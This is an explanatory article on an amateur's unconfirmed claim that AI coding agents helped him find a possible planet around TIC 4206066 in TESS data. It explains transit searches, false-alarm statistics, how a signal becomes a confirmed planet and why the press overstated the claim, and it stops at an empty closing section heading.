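# A possible planet found in NASA telescope data with Claude Code and Codex

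## What was reported and how a dip in starlight can reveal a planet

In October 2026 Pavel Rabtsevich, who has no training in astronomy, reported that AI coding agents had helped him find a possible exoplanet, a planet that orbits a star other than the Sun. He had no telescope and worked from the public data of the Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite (TESS), which was launched by NASA in 2018 and is operated by astronomers at MIT. The star, TIC 4206066, is a little smaller than the Sun and about 116 light-years away. It dims very slightly for about two hours every 3.18 days. Rabtsevich proposes that a planet about 1.4 times as wide as Earth causes the dimming by passing in front of the star, but the planet has not been confirmed.

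He made the claim on 7 October in a thread on X. In the first post, quoted in PCWPlus' *A Claude Code segítségével felfedezhettek egy új bolygót*, he wrote, "I think I found a planet nobody knew existed." Wright (2026) gives the fullest account of him in *Did Claude Help an Amateur Astronomer Discover a New Planet?*, describing him as a 28-year-old product manager living in Spain. Other coverage calls him a developer or an independent researcher.

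According to Wright, the search took place in September and used measurements that TESS had made between November 2025 and early January 2026. Rabtsevich then found the same dips in the star's data from 2018 and 2020. He asked MIT for closer measurements the next time TESS faced that part of the sky, and the mission approved the request for 31 October to 26 November. In the week of his thread, he published the times when the star should dim. On 16 October, Darth Sahara (2026) still called the object only a candidate in *Claude Code помог найти возможную экзопланету в архиве NASA* and added that even dips at the predicted times would not be final proof.

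### The transit method

Very few exoplanets show up in images, because their stars are much brighter and, seen from Earth, in almost the same spot. But a telescope can measure a star's brightness repeatedly, producing a record called a light curve. If a planet's orbit carries it between its star and Earth, it blocks a little of the starlight once per orbit. Astronomers call this passage a transit, and it appears in the light curve as a small dip that repeats at a fixed interval.

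That interval, called the period, is the length of the planet's year. Mercury's year is 88 days, so a period of 3.18 days means an orbit very close to the star.

The depth of the dip is the fraction of starlight lost, and it depends on how large the planet is compared with the star. A planet hides a disc of its own size, so the depth is roughly a ratio of two areas:

depth ≈ (planet's radius ÷ star's radius)²

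The Sun is about 109 times as wide as Earth. Seen from far away, Earth crossing the Sun would therefore block about 84 parts per million (ppm) of its light. Jupiter would block about 10,000 ppm, or one percent. The formula gives only the ratio of the planet's size to the star's, so calculating the planet's size in kilometres requires knowing the star's size. If the catalogue's value for the star's size is ten percent too low, the planet's calculated size will also be ten percent too low.

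The length of the dip follows from the same geometry. On a circular orbit of radius *a*, a planet travels 2π*a* in one period *P*. It travels 2*R* to cross the middle of a star of radius *R*, so the crossing takes about *P* × *R* ÷ (π*a*). For Earth and the Sun, that is 13 hours. A planet with a 3.18-day period around a star like the Sun would orbit at about nine times the star's radius and cross in 2.7 hours, or less if the star is smaller or the planet passes off-centre. The two hours reported for TIC 4206066 are consistent with this. That is weak evidence for a planet, since many other things could also cause a two-hour dip, but a twelve-hour dip with this period would have been evidence against one.

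Most planets never transit as seen from Earth, because their orbits are tilted and the planet passes above or below the star. For an orbit with a random tilt, the chance of a transit is about *R* ÷ *a*, the star's radius divided by the planet's distance from the star. For a planet at Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, the chance is half a percent, and the orbit must lie within 0.3 degrees of edge-on. For the 3.18-day orbit, the chance is about 11 percent, and the orbit can be up to 6 degrees from edge-on. So for each planet on an orbit like this that transits, about eight do not, and a flat light curve does not show that a star lacks planets.

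A small planet's dip can be smaller than the random scatter between one measurement and the next. To find it, astronomers fold the light curve, cutting it into pieces one orbital period long and laying them on top of each other. Averaging the pieces reduces the scatter roughly by the square root of the number of transits but preserves a real dip. Because the period isn't known in advance, a search program tries thousands of periods for each star and keeps those at which a dip appears. With enough stars and trial periods, noise alone will sometimes line up into something that looks like a transit.

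### What TESS records

Kepler, NASA's earlier planet-finding telescope, spent its main mission on one small patch of sky. TESS observes nearly the entire sky, as Notebookcheck's *Anyone can now hunt for exoplanets using NASA's new tool* explains, but it has to do so one sector at a time. A sector is a patch of sky that TESS watches for a set period, usually about four weeks. The list on the mission's site, MIT's *TESS Input Catalog*, so far runs from sectors 1 to 13 in the first year to sectors 108 to 121 in the ninth.

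In four weeks, a planet with a 3.18-day period transits about eight times. A planet with a two-month period transits once or not at all, so TESS finds mostly planets with short periods. After the four weeks, the telescope moves on and may not return to the same star for years.

Those long gaps help in measuring the period precisely. A planet with this period would complete about 800 orbits from 2018 to late 2025. An error of one minute in the period would grow to about 13 hours over that time, so if the same planet caused both the early and late dips, their timing determines its period to within seconds.

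TESS saves full-frame images of everything in its field of view, and it also saves a reading every two minutes for a selected list of stars. *Ground based light curve follow up validation observations* (2024), a George Mason University paper on the candidate TOI 5907.01, puts the list at 200,000 bright stars and the interval between full-frame images at 30 minutes. TESS used the 30-minute interval for the first two years of its mission, then shortened it to ten minutes and later to the present 200 seconds. A two-hour transit gets four readings at 30-minute intervals, 36 at 200-second intervals and 60 at two-minute intervals. More readings show the shape of the dip more clearly, and that shape is one of the things that can distinguish a planet from a pair of stars.

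Another advantage of the two-minute list, on which Rabtsevich obtained a place for November, is that software at NASA's Ames Research Center searches the two-minute data and produces reports on the results. NASA's *Data Validation (DV) Report for TESS ID 169249234* (2023), a typical example, covers one star in one sector. It includes the light curve, a fit to all the transits, and pixel-level images that help astronomers see whether the target or a neighbouring star dimmed.

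TESS data are public, and anyone with an internet connection can download them from MAST, an online archive. The George Mason paper on another candidate, TOI-5356.01, which is also titled *Ground based light curve follow up validation observations*, used TESS light curves from MAST. Making sense of the data is harder than downloading them, and until recently it meant learning to program or finding someone who could.

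### From a dip to a planet in the catalogue

A repeating dip may be a false alarm, produced by noise or the instrument. It may also be a false positive, a real dip caused by something other than a planet. The most common cause of false positives is an eclipsing binary, two stars that orbit each other and block each other's light. The binary does not have to be the star under study. If a faint pair far behind that star supplies a thousandth of the light that TESS collects, and loses half its brightness at each eclipse, the combined light drops by 500 ppm. The Sun would dim by about as much if a planet 2.4 times as wide as Earth crossed in front of it.

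A light curve shows how much a star's light dropped and when, but not the mass of whatever blocked it. Astronomers therefore vet signals using standard checks for false alarms and false positives, and many signals fail. Wanderers, a volunteer project that uses AI agents to check TESS data, had searched 1,998 stars by 30 November 2026 and ruled out all 23 of the strong repeating signals it found. This is a small sample from a pilot run, but it suggests that a repeating dip alone is weak evidence of a planet.

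A signal that passes some vetting becomes a planet candidate. NASA defines a candidate as a signal that is likely to be a planet but needs follow-up observations from other telescopes to confirm it. "Likely" is a little too strong for candidates in general, because the probability depends on how thoroughly someone has already tried to rule out a planet.

A validated planet is one step up, meaning that astronomers have calculated that the combined probability of the other explanations is very low, though they may not have measured the planet's mass. University of Warwick's *AI approach uncovers dozens of hidden planets in NASA's TESS data* describes how a team ran an AI tool called RAVEN on TESS observations of 2.2 million stars and validated over 100 planets, 31 of them newly detected.

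A confirmed planet is one that the official catalogue, the NASA Exoplanet Archive, accepts as a planet. The evidence can be a mass measurement, a validation, or something else independent of the original dips. In October 2026 IPAC, the Caltech centre that runs the archive, reported in *(More Than) One Thousand TESS Planets!* that 70 additions in a single week had brought the number of confirmed planets to 6,445. The same additions brought the number of planets discovered with TESS data to 1,000.

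One star can have planets on different rungs of this ladder. In NASA Exoplanet Archive's *TOI-4405 Overview* there are two entries for a star about 0.69 times as wide as the Sun:

| Name | Period | Width compared with Earth | Depth from the formula above | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TOI-4405 b | 5.92 days | 2.56 | about 1,160 ppm | confirmed, 2026 |
| TOI-4405.02 | 1.09 days | 1.36 | about 330 ppm | candidate, listed since 2022 |

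The larger planet is confirmed, so its name includes a letter. The smaller object still has a candidate number after four years. Rabtsevich's proposed planet is about the size of the smaller object. It is also a candidate, but a less official one, because he did the vetting described in the press himself.

### Claude Code and Codex

Rabtsevich mainly used Claude Code (from the AI company Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and a third tool called Jev. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs and act on the results. Ballyhoura Observatory's *My ideas on Generative AI use in Astronomy* describes Claude Code as a command-line tool that takes instructions in ordinary language. Claude Code saves its code as files on the user's machine, then runs, tests and revises that code until it behaves as expected.

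Someone with a folder of light curves can ask such an agent to look for repeating dips. The agent opens a few files to see how they are laid out, writes a program to read all of them, runs it, fixes any errors, and produces a ranked list of stars with charts. It can also draw on the astronomical literature. In *Two Amateur Astronomers Used OpenAI's Codex and Astra*, Faisal (2026) reports that Codex compared published methods of finding transits and combined them into one program, which then scanned the light curves of about 100,000 stars.

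In work of this kind, an ordinary program does the measuring, so anyone who wants to check a result can read the code and run it again on the same public files. The AI model's judgement affects the choice of method and the interpretation of the output, where a mistake may not produce an error message. Ballyhoura Observatory makes a similar distinction and argues that generative AI is better suited to be a "research assistant" and "coding partner" than an oracle that extracts insights from raw data.

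Coding agents also differ from ExoMiner++, a specialised model that NASA uses on TESS data to predict which possible transits are due to planets. Claude Code and Codex are general tools, and how well they do astronomy depends a lot on what the user asks for and accepts.

### The claim and the headlines

Press coverage of the thread ranged from careful to wrong, sometimes within one outlet. On 11 October the French site Journal du Geek published *Grâce à Claude Code, cet internaute affirme avoir trouvé « une planète »* (Coirault, 2026). In the headline, Rabtsevich claims to have found a planet, while the summary calls it a candidate. Three days later the same site published *Depuis son bureau avec l'aide de l'IA, ce chercheur indépendant* (Carballeda, 2026), whose headline ended with the claim that he had just discovered a new planet. Nothing had happened in between to justify the change,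 and TESS was not due to observe the star for another two weeks. The PCWPlus and Darth Sahara headlines both included "may have" or "possible", and Wright's is a question.

Rabtsevich was more cautious than the boldest of these. He told Wright that the pattern might have another cause, and wrote in his thread that he would also post the result if the star failed to dim on time. But his opening post contributed to the exaggeration. Its first sentence includes "I think", but the post goes on to say that the planet has been "hiding in NASA telescope data for seven years" and invites readers to fly to it, presumably in a simulation, so a hurried reader could easily take it for an announcement.

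According to Wright's description, TESS was going to face that part of the sky anyway, and Rabtsevich's request concerned how it would record his star. Coirault summarizes this as NASA granting him an observing slot on TESS, which sounds as if the telescope turned towards the star because of his evidence. Approval meant that someone thought the star was worth measuring, which requires much less evidence than concluding that the planet is real.

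Even Wright, who is careful about TIC 4206066, wrongly credits ExoMiner++ with identifying around 7,000 exoplanets. NASA's figure is 7,000 candidates. If all of them were planets, that one model would have more than doubled the number known. NASA's usual wording is a better guide. In its *Discovery Alert* on HD 137010 b, an object that might resemble a very cold Earth, NASA calls it a "candidate planet" and a "possible rocky planet", although it already has a planet's name and an artist's portrait.

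## The search through 126,000 stars with coding agents

Rabtsevich began with a single set of TESS data, apparently from Sector 98, since Wright links to the mission's page for that sector and the dates fit. According to MIT's *Observation Sector 98*, the telescope watched that part of the sky for four orbits around Earth, from 9 November 2025 to 5 January 2026. Only one earlier sector had covered as many orbits. NASA's *Sector 98* lists 55.94 days of data collection. A planet with a 3.18-day period transits 17 or 18 times in 56 days, about twice as many times as in an ordinary sector, so Sector 98 was a good place to look for small planets. It is unclear whether Rabtsevich chose it for that reason.

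Rabtsevich counted more than 126,000 stars in the data. Most of their light curves must have come from the full-frame images, because the two-minute list has only about 200,000 stars across the whole sky, and one sector covers about a twentieth of the sky. One image every 200 seconds for 56 days gives about 24,000 readings per star, or three billion in all. MIT and NASA's Ames Research Center both publish ready-made light curves from the full-frame images. He probably used one of these collections, since making light curves from raw images is a large project.

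He gave the data to Claude Code, Codex and Jev, a tool from TypeSafe, and asked them to look for dimming that could indicate planets. He narrowed the results over repeated rounds and settled on TIC 4206066. He told Wright that the search and the dozens of later tests on that star took about two weeks.

### What Rabtsevich decided and what the agents did

Rabtsevich says he planned the search, chose the tests, judged whether each result was strong enough and decided what to keep. "I didn't take the models' first answers," he told Wright. He pushed the models to improve their methods and checked their answers against other models. He also says he couldn't have processed a data set of this size without AI models.

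If "their own methods" is meant literally, the agents made many of the technical choices, such as how to clean the light curves, which periods to try and how to estimate the noise. Those choices determine which stars reach the top of the list, so someone who reviews only the top of the list does so after most of the selection has happened. Since Rabtsevich has no training in astronomy, he presumably relied on the models' explanations when he decided what counted as strong. This doesn't make the result wrong, but he decided less of the search than "I decided" suggests.

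Checking one model against another can catch programming errors and invented facts. It is less useful for catching flaws in the data, because every model that analyses the same light curve will find the same dip, whatever caused it. The models have also learned from much of the same literature, so they may share mistaken assumptions.

Kevin Hardegree-Ullman, a research scientist at the NASA Exoplanet Science Institute, told Wright that people will probably keep using AI tools to "string together publicly available code" for searches and basic vetting. That is probably an accurate description of this search. Astronomers worked out how to search for transits more than twenty years ago, and free programs exist for every step. The agents' main contribution was probably letting someone who had never used those programs assemble them into a working search within days.

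### How a transit search works

Neither Wright nor the other press accounts name the algorithm the agents used. An agent asked to look for transits would most likely use the standard method, which is to remove slow changes in brightness, fold the light curve, fit a box-shaped dip and rank the results.

The program has to remove slow changes because stars vary in brightness on their own. Dark spots rotating in and out of view can change a star's brightness by thousands of parts per million (ppm) over several days, while a planet slightly larger than Earth causes a dip of perhaps 200 ppm. The program estimates the slow trend, for instance by taking the median brightness in a window of about a day around each reading, and divides the light curve by it. If the window were only two or three hours long, the estimated trend would follow the dip of a two-hour transit, and the division would erase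 it. A week-long window would leave much of the star's own variation in place.

The program then folds the flattened light curve at a trial period. If that period is slightly too short, each transit lands a little later than the last, and the dip smears out. With 17 transits, each two hours long, an error of seven and a half minutes in the period moves the last transit two hours from the first, so the trial periods have to be close together.

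Most searches look for a dip in a folded light curve with box least squares, a method that Géza Kovács, Shay Zucker and Tsevi Mazeh published in 2002. It approximates a transit as a box, with constant brightness outside the dip and a lower constant brightness inside it. Real transits have sloping sides and a rounded floor, but the difference hardly matters for a dip this shallow.

For a given box, the calculation is short. Suppose that a light curve has *n* equally precise readings and that the program has subtracted the average, so that the values average zero. Let *r* be the fraction of readings inside the box, and let *s* be the sum of the values inside the box divided by *n*. The best-fitting level inside the box is then *s* ÷ *r*, and the best-fitting level outside is −*s* ÷ (1 − *r*). Compared with a flat line, the box lowers the mean squared error by

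improvement = *s*² ÷ [*r*(1 − *r*)]

For each period, the program tries boxes of different lengths at different positions and keeps the one with the largest improvement. A transiting planet shows up as a sharp peak in the improvement at its period, usually with smaller peaks at half and twice that period. Because *s* is squared, a brief brightening scores the same as a dip of equal size, so the program also has to check that the level is lower inside the box than outside it.

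humancto's *Live Results from NASA TESS Data*, a search of 200 stars that already had planet candidates, uses 15,000 periods, 200 positions and eight lengths, which makes 24 million boxes per star. That number is not much of an obstacle for a computer. If a program needed one second per star, it could search 126,000 stars in 35 hours on a single processor core.

Finally, the program ranks the stars, usually by the signal-to-noise ratio of the best box:

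signal-to-noise ratio = (depth ÷ noise over one transit) × √(number of transits)

The noise over one transit is how much the star's two-hour average brightness typically varies when nothing is crossing it. If the depth is 200 ppm and this noise is 100 ppm, a single transit has a ratio of 2, which is too low to be useful. Eight transits, as in an ordinary sector, raise the ratio to 5.7, and the 17 in Sector 98 raise it to 8.2. The 100 ppm noise is only an example, but the longer sector would improve the ratio by about the same factor for any star.

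humancto uses a slightly different formula, which divides the depth by the scatter of single readings and multiplies by the square root of the number of readings inside the dips. The two formulas agree if the error in each reading is independent of the errors in its neighbours. In real light curves neighbouring errors are often similar, so averaging the 36 readings in a two-hour transit reduces the noise by less than a factor of six. The formula based on single readings then makes the signal look stronger than it is.

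### How many false alarms to expect

A search of 126,000 stars involves so many tests that noise alone will produce some large ratios. The threshold therefore has to be higher than it would be for a test of one star at one period, where a ratio of 5 would be impressive.

The 24 million boxes per star amount to far fewer separate tests, because boxes that almost coincide contain nearly the same readings. For two-hour dips, 56 days of data and periods from one to 14 days, about 1,800 periods are distinguishable. At each period, the dip can fall in about 60 separate places on average. That makes roughly 100,000 separate tests per star, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ for the whole search. The expected numbers of false alarms below assume that the noise follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), with one sigma equal to a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.

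| Threshold | Chance that noise exceeds it in one test | Expected false alarms in the whole search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 sigma | 1 in 32,000 | about 400,000 |
| 5 sigma | 1 in 3.5 million | about 3,600 |
| 6 sigma | 1 in 1 billion | about 12 |
| 7.1 sigma | 1 in 1.6 trillion | about 0.008 |

NASA used a threshold of 7.1 sigma for Kepler, and the table shows why. A threshold of 4 sigma would produce three false alarms for every star in the search, while 7.1 sigma would probably produce none. The right threshold also depends on the number of stars. humancto requires a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 6, which is reasonable for 200 stars, where Gaussian noise would exceed it about 0.02 times. For 126,000 stars, the same threshold would produce about a dozen false alarms. The press accounts do not give Rabtsevich's threshold or the signal-to-noise ratio of the dips in Sector 98, so TIC 4206066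 can't be placed in the table.

Real noise causes more false alarms than the table suggests. The number of extreme values depends heavily on how accurately the program estimates the noise. If the true noise is 20 percent higher than the estimate, a signal that appears to reach 7.1 sigma reaches only 5.9, and the expected number of false alarms rises from 0.008 to about 20.

The telescope also produces dips of its own. MIT's guide to the catalogue of TESS signals lists two common causes. Light scatters into the camera when the Earth or the Moon comes close to the field of view, and momentum dumps, in which the spacecraft adjusts the spinning wheels that control where it points, can leave artefacts in the data. NASA records one momentum dump in each of the first three stretches of Sector 98, which lasted about a week each. Artefacts from them would tend to repeat roughly every seven days, or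 to appear in a search at a simple fraction of that, such as 3.5 days. The 3.18-day period found for TIC 4206066 is not especially close to 3.5 days, which counts slightly in its favour.

Because of such effects, astronomers often measure the false-alarm rate from the data. They can turn every light curve upside down, so that real transits become brightenings, and count how many "planets" the program still finds. They can also scramble the order of the data. Jaden Tripp, an independent researcher in Utah, made 105 scrambled versions of the 2026 data for a different star, GJ 774, and none had a dip as deep as the real one (Tripp 2026, *A Sub-Earth-Sized TESS Planet Candidate*). Tripp puts the chance of a false alarm for that star at under 3 percent. That limit is useful for one star, but a 3 percent chance for each of 126,000 stars would allow almost 3,800 false alarms. Astronomers doing a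 large search have to run such checks on thousands of stars to measure their own program's false-alarm rate.

Even a perfect estimate of the noise would not remove real dips that planets didn't cause. Wanderers ruled out 23 strong repeating signals from 1,998 stars. At that rate, 126,000 stars would yield about 1,450. This is a rough guide because Rabtsevich's program may have been stricter or looser, but he probably had to reject hundreds of strong signals before settling on one star.

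Repeatedly revising the method adds to the problem, because each new version is another search of the same data. A person who keeps revising until a convincing candidate appears will sometimes end up with a version that makes noise look like a signal. This matters little for a strong signal, since ten complete searches would raise the expected number of Gaussian false alarms above 7.1 sigma only from 0.008 to 0.08. It could matter a lot for a signal near 5 or 6 sigma.

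Rabtsevich addressed much of this well by looking for the same dips in the star's data from 2018 and 2020, where he needed far fewer tests. He already had the star and the 3.18-day period, so he only had to check the 38 two-hour slots in that period where the dip could fall. The chance that Gaussian noise produces a 4-sigma dip in any of them is about one in 800, whereas in the full search one would expect noise to produce 400,000 such dips. Wright gives no figure for how clear the earlier dips were. According to Darth Sahara, Rabtsevich counted 23 dips across the three data sets. If 17 of those were in Sector 98, only six came from the older data, although two ordinary sectors have room for about 16. Gaps in the data may explain some of the difference. With so few older dips, the agreement between the years would be weaker evidence than it sounds.

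### Why the official searches had not listed the star

Others had searched these data for planets before Rabtsevich. The TESS mission has its own search programs, called pipelines. SPOC, at NASA Ames, searches the two-minute data, and MIT's Quick-Look Pipeline searches light curves from the full-frame images. MIT also searches faint stars separately. The Quick-Look Pipeline uses box least squares, so an agent using this standard method would have repeated much of what MIT's software does routinely.

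A signal that passes a pipeline's threshold is called a threshold-crossing event. According to MIT, software then sorts these events. The Quick-Look Pipeline uses a program called Astronet, which scores each signal on how much it resembles an eclipse, a single dip, a close pair of stars or junk. People review the signals that remain. The astronomer Hugh Osborn, who helped run this process at MIT in 2020, recalls in *The Exo-Neptune Census* that the team's job was to read the reports on planet-like signals from two automated pipelines. A signal that the team considers a likely planet becomes a TESS Object of Interest, or TOI, and joins the official list of targets for follow-up. Outsiders can also submit candidates, some of which become TOIs.

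Rabtsevich presents his planet as unknown, which implies that it is not a TOI, but the official software may still have detected it. Since 2025, MIT has also maintained a catalogue of every threshold-crossing event from the three searches, including those that went no further. It might contain an entry for TIC 4206066 with a period of 3.18 days. If a reviewer had rejected that signal, the reason would matter. If software had discarded it without a human decision, which MIT says can happen when a signal is too weak or a star too faint, Rabtsevich would have recovered a discarded signal. If there were no entry, his search would have found a signal that the official ones missed, or one that isn't really there. None of the press accounts mentions whether he checked the catalogue.

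Tripp's star shows that a signal can stay in this catalogue without becoming a TOI. The star is one of a pair of red dwarfs about 42 light-years away and dims by 365 ppm every 4.2 days. SPOC detected the dips with a score of 7.95, above the threshold, but the signal was not a TOI as of October 2026. One reason may be that the two stars are less than one TESS pixel apart, which makes it hard to tell which of them is dimming.

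Tripp also points out that signals too weak for earlier searches cross the threshold as TESS collects more data. This is a plausible explanation for TIC 4206066, because an ordinary sector in 2018 or 2020 would have contained only about eight transits, which left the ratio at 5.7 in the example above. The much longer Sector 98 ended in January 2026, only eight months before Rabtsevich's search. The mission's reviewers could have been working through a backlog, or the signal could have been just below the threshold in the official light curves and just above it in his.

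Faintness is a less likely reason. A star slightly smaller than the Sun at 116 light-years would be about eighth magnitude, too faint for the naked eye but bright for TESS. Much of what the official searches miss is fainter. Roth and Hartman (2026) searched full-frame images with machine learning and found 10,091 new candidates and 1,052 known ones. They say that such searches are particularly useful for faint stars. Since thousands of plausible signals are missing from the official list, the absence of TIC 4206066 is not suspicious in itself. But more people and programs have examined the bright stars, so it is harder to explain why a signal around one of them was missed.

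Supporting the claim that nobody knew about the planet also requires searching more than the TOI list. For GJ 774, Tripp checked the official and community candidates, the NASA Exoplanet Archive, a second planet catalogue, the candidate lists from ExoMiner++ and RAVEN, and the published literature on both stars. An agent could do the same for TIC 4206066 in minutes. Rabtsevich may well have asked one to, but the coverage doesn't describe such a search.

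### What the accounts leave out

Wright, Darth Sahara and PCWPlus describe the search only in general terms, without giving the prompts, the code, the exact data files or the number of candidates that Rabtsevich rejected. They also don't specify what each tool did, so it is unclear whether Claude Code, Codex or Jev first picked out the star.

The number of rejected candidates would show how selective the search was. TIC 4206066 was a strong candidate from the start if it was one of five signals above a high threshold. But if Rabtsevich chose it from several hundred because the models gave the most encouraging answers about it, the evidence for a planet would come almost entirely from the older data and the later tests.

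It would also help to know whether the program found planets that astronomers had already confirmed. Sector 98 must contain some, and a working search should recover most of those with short periods and deep transits. This test is easy to run. The Codex search of Kepler data that Faisal describes, for example, picked up ten confirmed planets. Finding known giants would not show that a program can detect a 200 ppm dip, however. Astronomers test for that by adding artificial transits of different depths to real light curves and counting how many the program recovers.

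The prompts are probably the least important omission. They would interest anyone who wants to repeat the experiment with an agent, but the same prompt can produce a different program each time. With the code and a list of the files, someone else could rerun the original search and see where TIC 4206066 ranked, which stars ranked above it, and whether a small change in how the program removes the slow variations makes the dip disappear.

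## The measured signal and the planet it would imply

Without the code, outsiders can't rerun Rabtsevich's search, but they can check whether the figures reported for TIC 4206066 agree with each other.

| Quantity | Reported value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time between dips | 3.18 days | measurement |
| Length of each dip | about two hours | measurement |
| Number of dips | 23, from 2018, 2020 and 2025–26 | count |
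| Planet's width | just over 1.4 times Earth's | calculation from the depth and the star's width |
| Planet's temperature | about 1,000 °F | calculation from the star and the orbit |
| Star | a little smaller than the Sun, about 116 light-years away | presumably a star catalogue |
| Second, weaker signal | every 11.13 days | measurement |

The press accounts omit the depth of the dips and the radius of the star, which are both needed to check the planet's size. The TESS Input Catalog (TIC) lists estimates of the radius, mass, temperature and brightness of most stars TESS observes, but none of the accounts quotes its values for this star. Wright describes the star as "a little smaller than our own Sun", which could mean 0.95 or 0.7 times the Sun's width. The other figures can still be tested against stars of different sizes.

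### The size of the planet

Wright's "1.4 times bigger than Earth" could refer to width or volume, but Darth Sahara specifies the radius. A star 0.9 times as wide as the Sun is about 98 times as wide as Earth, so a planet of 1.4 Earth radii would be 0.0143 times as wide as the star. Squaring that ratio gives the fraction of the star's light the planet would block, about 200 ppm. If the star were 0.7 times as wide as the Sun, the same planet would block about 340 ppm.

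The formula works well on known planets. For example, IPAC lists a planet with 0.129 times the radius of its star, and the star is 0.868 times as wide as the Sun. Multiplying these numbers and converting to Earth widths gives a planet 12.2 times as wide as Earth, which agrees with the listed value. This planet blocks 1.7 percent of its star's light, roughly 80 times the share that the planet proposed for TIC 4206066 would block.

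A small planet can cause a fairly deep dip if its star is small. IPAC's *TOI-206 Overview* describes a planet about 1.3 times as wide as Earth that blocks 0.13 percent of its star's light, or 1,320 ppm, because the star is about a third as wide as the Sun. Rabtsevich's planet would be slightly larger, but its dips would be four to seven times shallower.

IPAC lists two estimates of the radius of TOI-206's planet, 1.30 ± 0.05 and 1.53 ± 0.10 times Earth's. The gap is more than twice the larger error, even though this planet is confirmed and its dips are much easier to measure than the candidate's. The candidate's estimated radius of just over 1.4 times Earth's is therefore probably less certain than it sounds.

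An error in the star's size would matter more than an equal percentage error in the depth, because the planet's radius is proportional to the star's radius but only to the square root of the depth. If Rabtsevich's calculation used a star of 0.7 solar radii and the true value is 0.9, the planet would be 1.8 times as wide as Earth. Most planets of 1.4 Earth radii seem to be rocky, while many near 1.8 have a thick layer of gas, so the larger size would make a gas layer more likely. Astronomers could only determine which type it is by measuring its mass.

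### The orbit and the length of the dips

Kepler's third law gives the size of the orbit. If *a* is the planet's distance from the star in units of the Earth–Sun distance, *M* is the star's mass in Suns and *P* is the period in years, then

*a*³ = *M* × *P*²

A period of 3.18 days is 0.0087 years. For a star as massive as the Sun, *a* is 0.042, and for a star with 0.7 times that mass, it is 0.038. The exact mass has little effect because *a* depends on the cube root of the mass. In either case, the planet would be about a tenth as far from its star as Mercury is from the Sun.

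At that distance, a planet would take about 2.1 hours to cross the middle of a star of 0.7 solar radii and 2.5 hours for one of 0.9. The reported two hours fits the smaller size if the planet passes close to the star's centre, or the larger size if its path lies about 60 percent of the way from the centre to the edge. Both paths are ordinary, so the duration can't determine the star's size.

The transit's duration counts against a much smaller star. On a circular orbit, a transit is longest when the planet crosses the centre of the star, and for a star half as wide as the Sun that maximum would be about 1.7 hours. This is a useful check because the duration is a separate measurement. The planet's radius and temperature are calculated by assuming that a planet causes the dips, so they can't help show whether it exists.

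### The temperature fits a smaller star better

Astronomers usually estimate a planet's temperature by assuming that it gives off as much heat as it absorbs from its star. It absorbs light over the area of its disc and radiates from its whole surface, which is four times as large. If *A* is the fraction of light it reflects, *R* is the star's radius and *a* is now in the same units as *R*, the result is

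planet's temperature = star's temperature × √(*R* ÷ 2*a*) × (1 − *A*)^¼

This is the equilibrium temperature. It ignores any warming by an atmosphere and averages over the day and night sides, which would differ greatly on a planet this close to its star. The formula uses kelvins, and 1,000 °F is about 810 K.

Two stars in IPAC's listings illustrate the possibilities. One has a radius of 0.697 solar radii and a temperature of 4,360 K. The other, mentioned above, has a radius of 0.868 solar radii and a temperature of 5,298 K. Both have planets with periods of about four days, so their measured orbits need only a small adjustment to 3.18 days.

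| | Smaller, cooler star | Near-solar star |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Star's radius (Sun = 1) | 0.697 | 0.868 |
| Star's temperature | 4,360 K | 5,298 K |
| Orbit, in star radii | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| Planet's temperature if it reflects no light | 900 K (1,160 °F) | 1,180 K (1,670 °F) |
| Planet's temperature if it reflects 30 percent, like Earth | 830 K (1,030 °F) | 1,080 K (1,490 °F) |

The reported temperature fits a planet around the smaller star well if the planet is about as reflective as Earth. To be that cool around the near-solar star, it would have to reflect nearly 80 percent of the light it receives, about as much as cloud-covered Venus. Otherwise, it would be 270 to 370 K hotter than reported, a gap that differences in method can't easily explain. For comparison, IPAC's two temperatures for TOI-206's planet, 910 and 840 K, differ by only 70 K.

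So the star may be closer to 0.7 than 0.9 times the Sun's width, in which case "a little smaller" understates the difference. Or the temperature may be wrong. Its units may have been mixed up, because a planet on this orbit around a star of 0.95 solar radii would be at roughly 1,000 degrees Celsius, but there is no direct evidence of this.

The star's brightness would settle whether it is near-solar or smaller, but the figures in the press can't. At 116 light-years, the near-solar star would be of about eighth magnitude, and the smaller one, which gives off less than a third as much light, would be of about tenth. TESS measures fainter stars less precisely, so if the star is the smaller one, it is a little easier to understand why the official searches had not listed a planet there.

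The discrepancy is little evidence for or against the planet's existence, but it matters more for the planet's estimated size, because a calculation that used the wrong star for the temperature may also have used it for the radius.

### The same dips in 2018 and 2020

MIT gives the centre of Sector 98 as about 31 degrees south of the celestial equator. TESS had already covered the southern sky in its first and third years, so there are older data for the star from 2018 and 2020. Wright reports that the same dips appeared in both years "at the same frequency".

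If that is right, it also counts against explanations other than random noise. Starspots can cause repeated dimming, but they form and fade over weeks or months, so they would not keep the same rhythm for seven years. A fault during one observing run would not normally return years later with the same period, especially since the star probably fell on different camera pixels.

The same spacing is not enough to show that one planet causes all the dips. A whole number of orbits must also fit between any two dips, even those separated by a gap of several years. About 570 orbits fit between late 2020 and late 2025. Adding or removing one changes the period by only eight minutes, so someone who doesn't know the period well could make almost any two groups of dips appear to line up.

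Sector 98 is long enough to prevent this. If Rabtsevich could time each of 17 dips to within 15 minutes, the sector alone would give the period to within about 45 seconds. Over 570 orbits, that error would grow to seven hours, far less than the 76 hours between transits. Only one number of orbits would then be plausible, and the older dips would have to occur at the right time as well as the right interval.

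Readers can't check this with the period reported in the press. That figure is rounded to 3.18 days, so it could be off by up to seven minutes per orbit, which adds up to about four days when counting back to 2018. Rabtsevich must have a more precise value, which would make the check simple.

Even three older dips from each year could be useful. If each is 200 ppm deep with 100 ppm of noise, the three from one year have a combined signal-to-noise ratio of about 3.5. Gaussian noise would produce a dip that strong somewhere in the 3.18-day cycle about one time in 100. A match in one of the two years would be decent evidence against a false alarm, and a match in both, at the right times, would be strong evidence.

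The depth should also be the same in all three sets of data, within measurement error, because neither the planet nor the star would have changed size. A clear difference would suggest that some of the light, or the dip itself, comes from a neighbouring star, since the amount of a neighbour's light in the measurement can change when the telescope's position changes. The accounts don't give a separate depth for each set.

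The older dips make it much more likely that something really blocks the light of this star, or of one very close to it in the sky, every 3.18 days. But none of this distinguishes a planet from an eclipsing binary, whose eclipses can be just as regular over seven years.

### The weaker signal at 11.13 days

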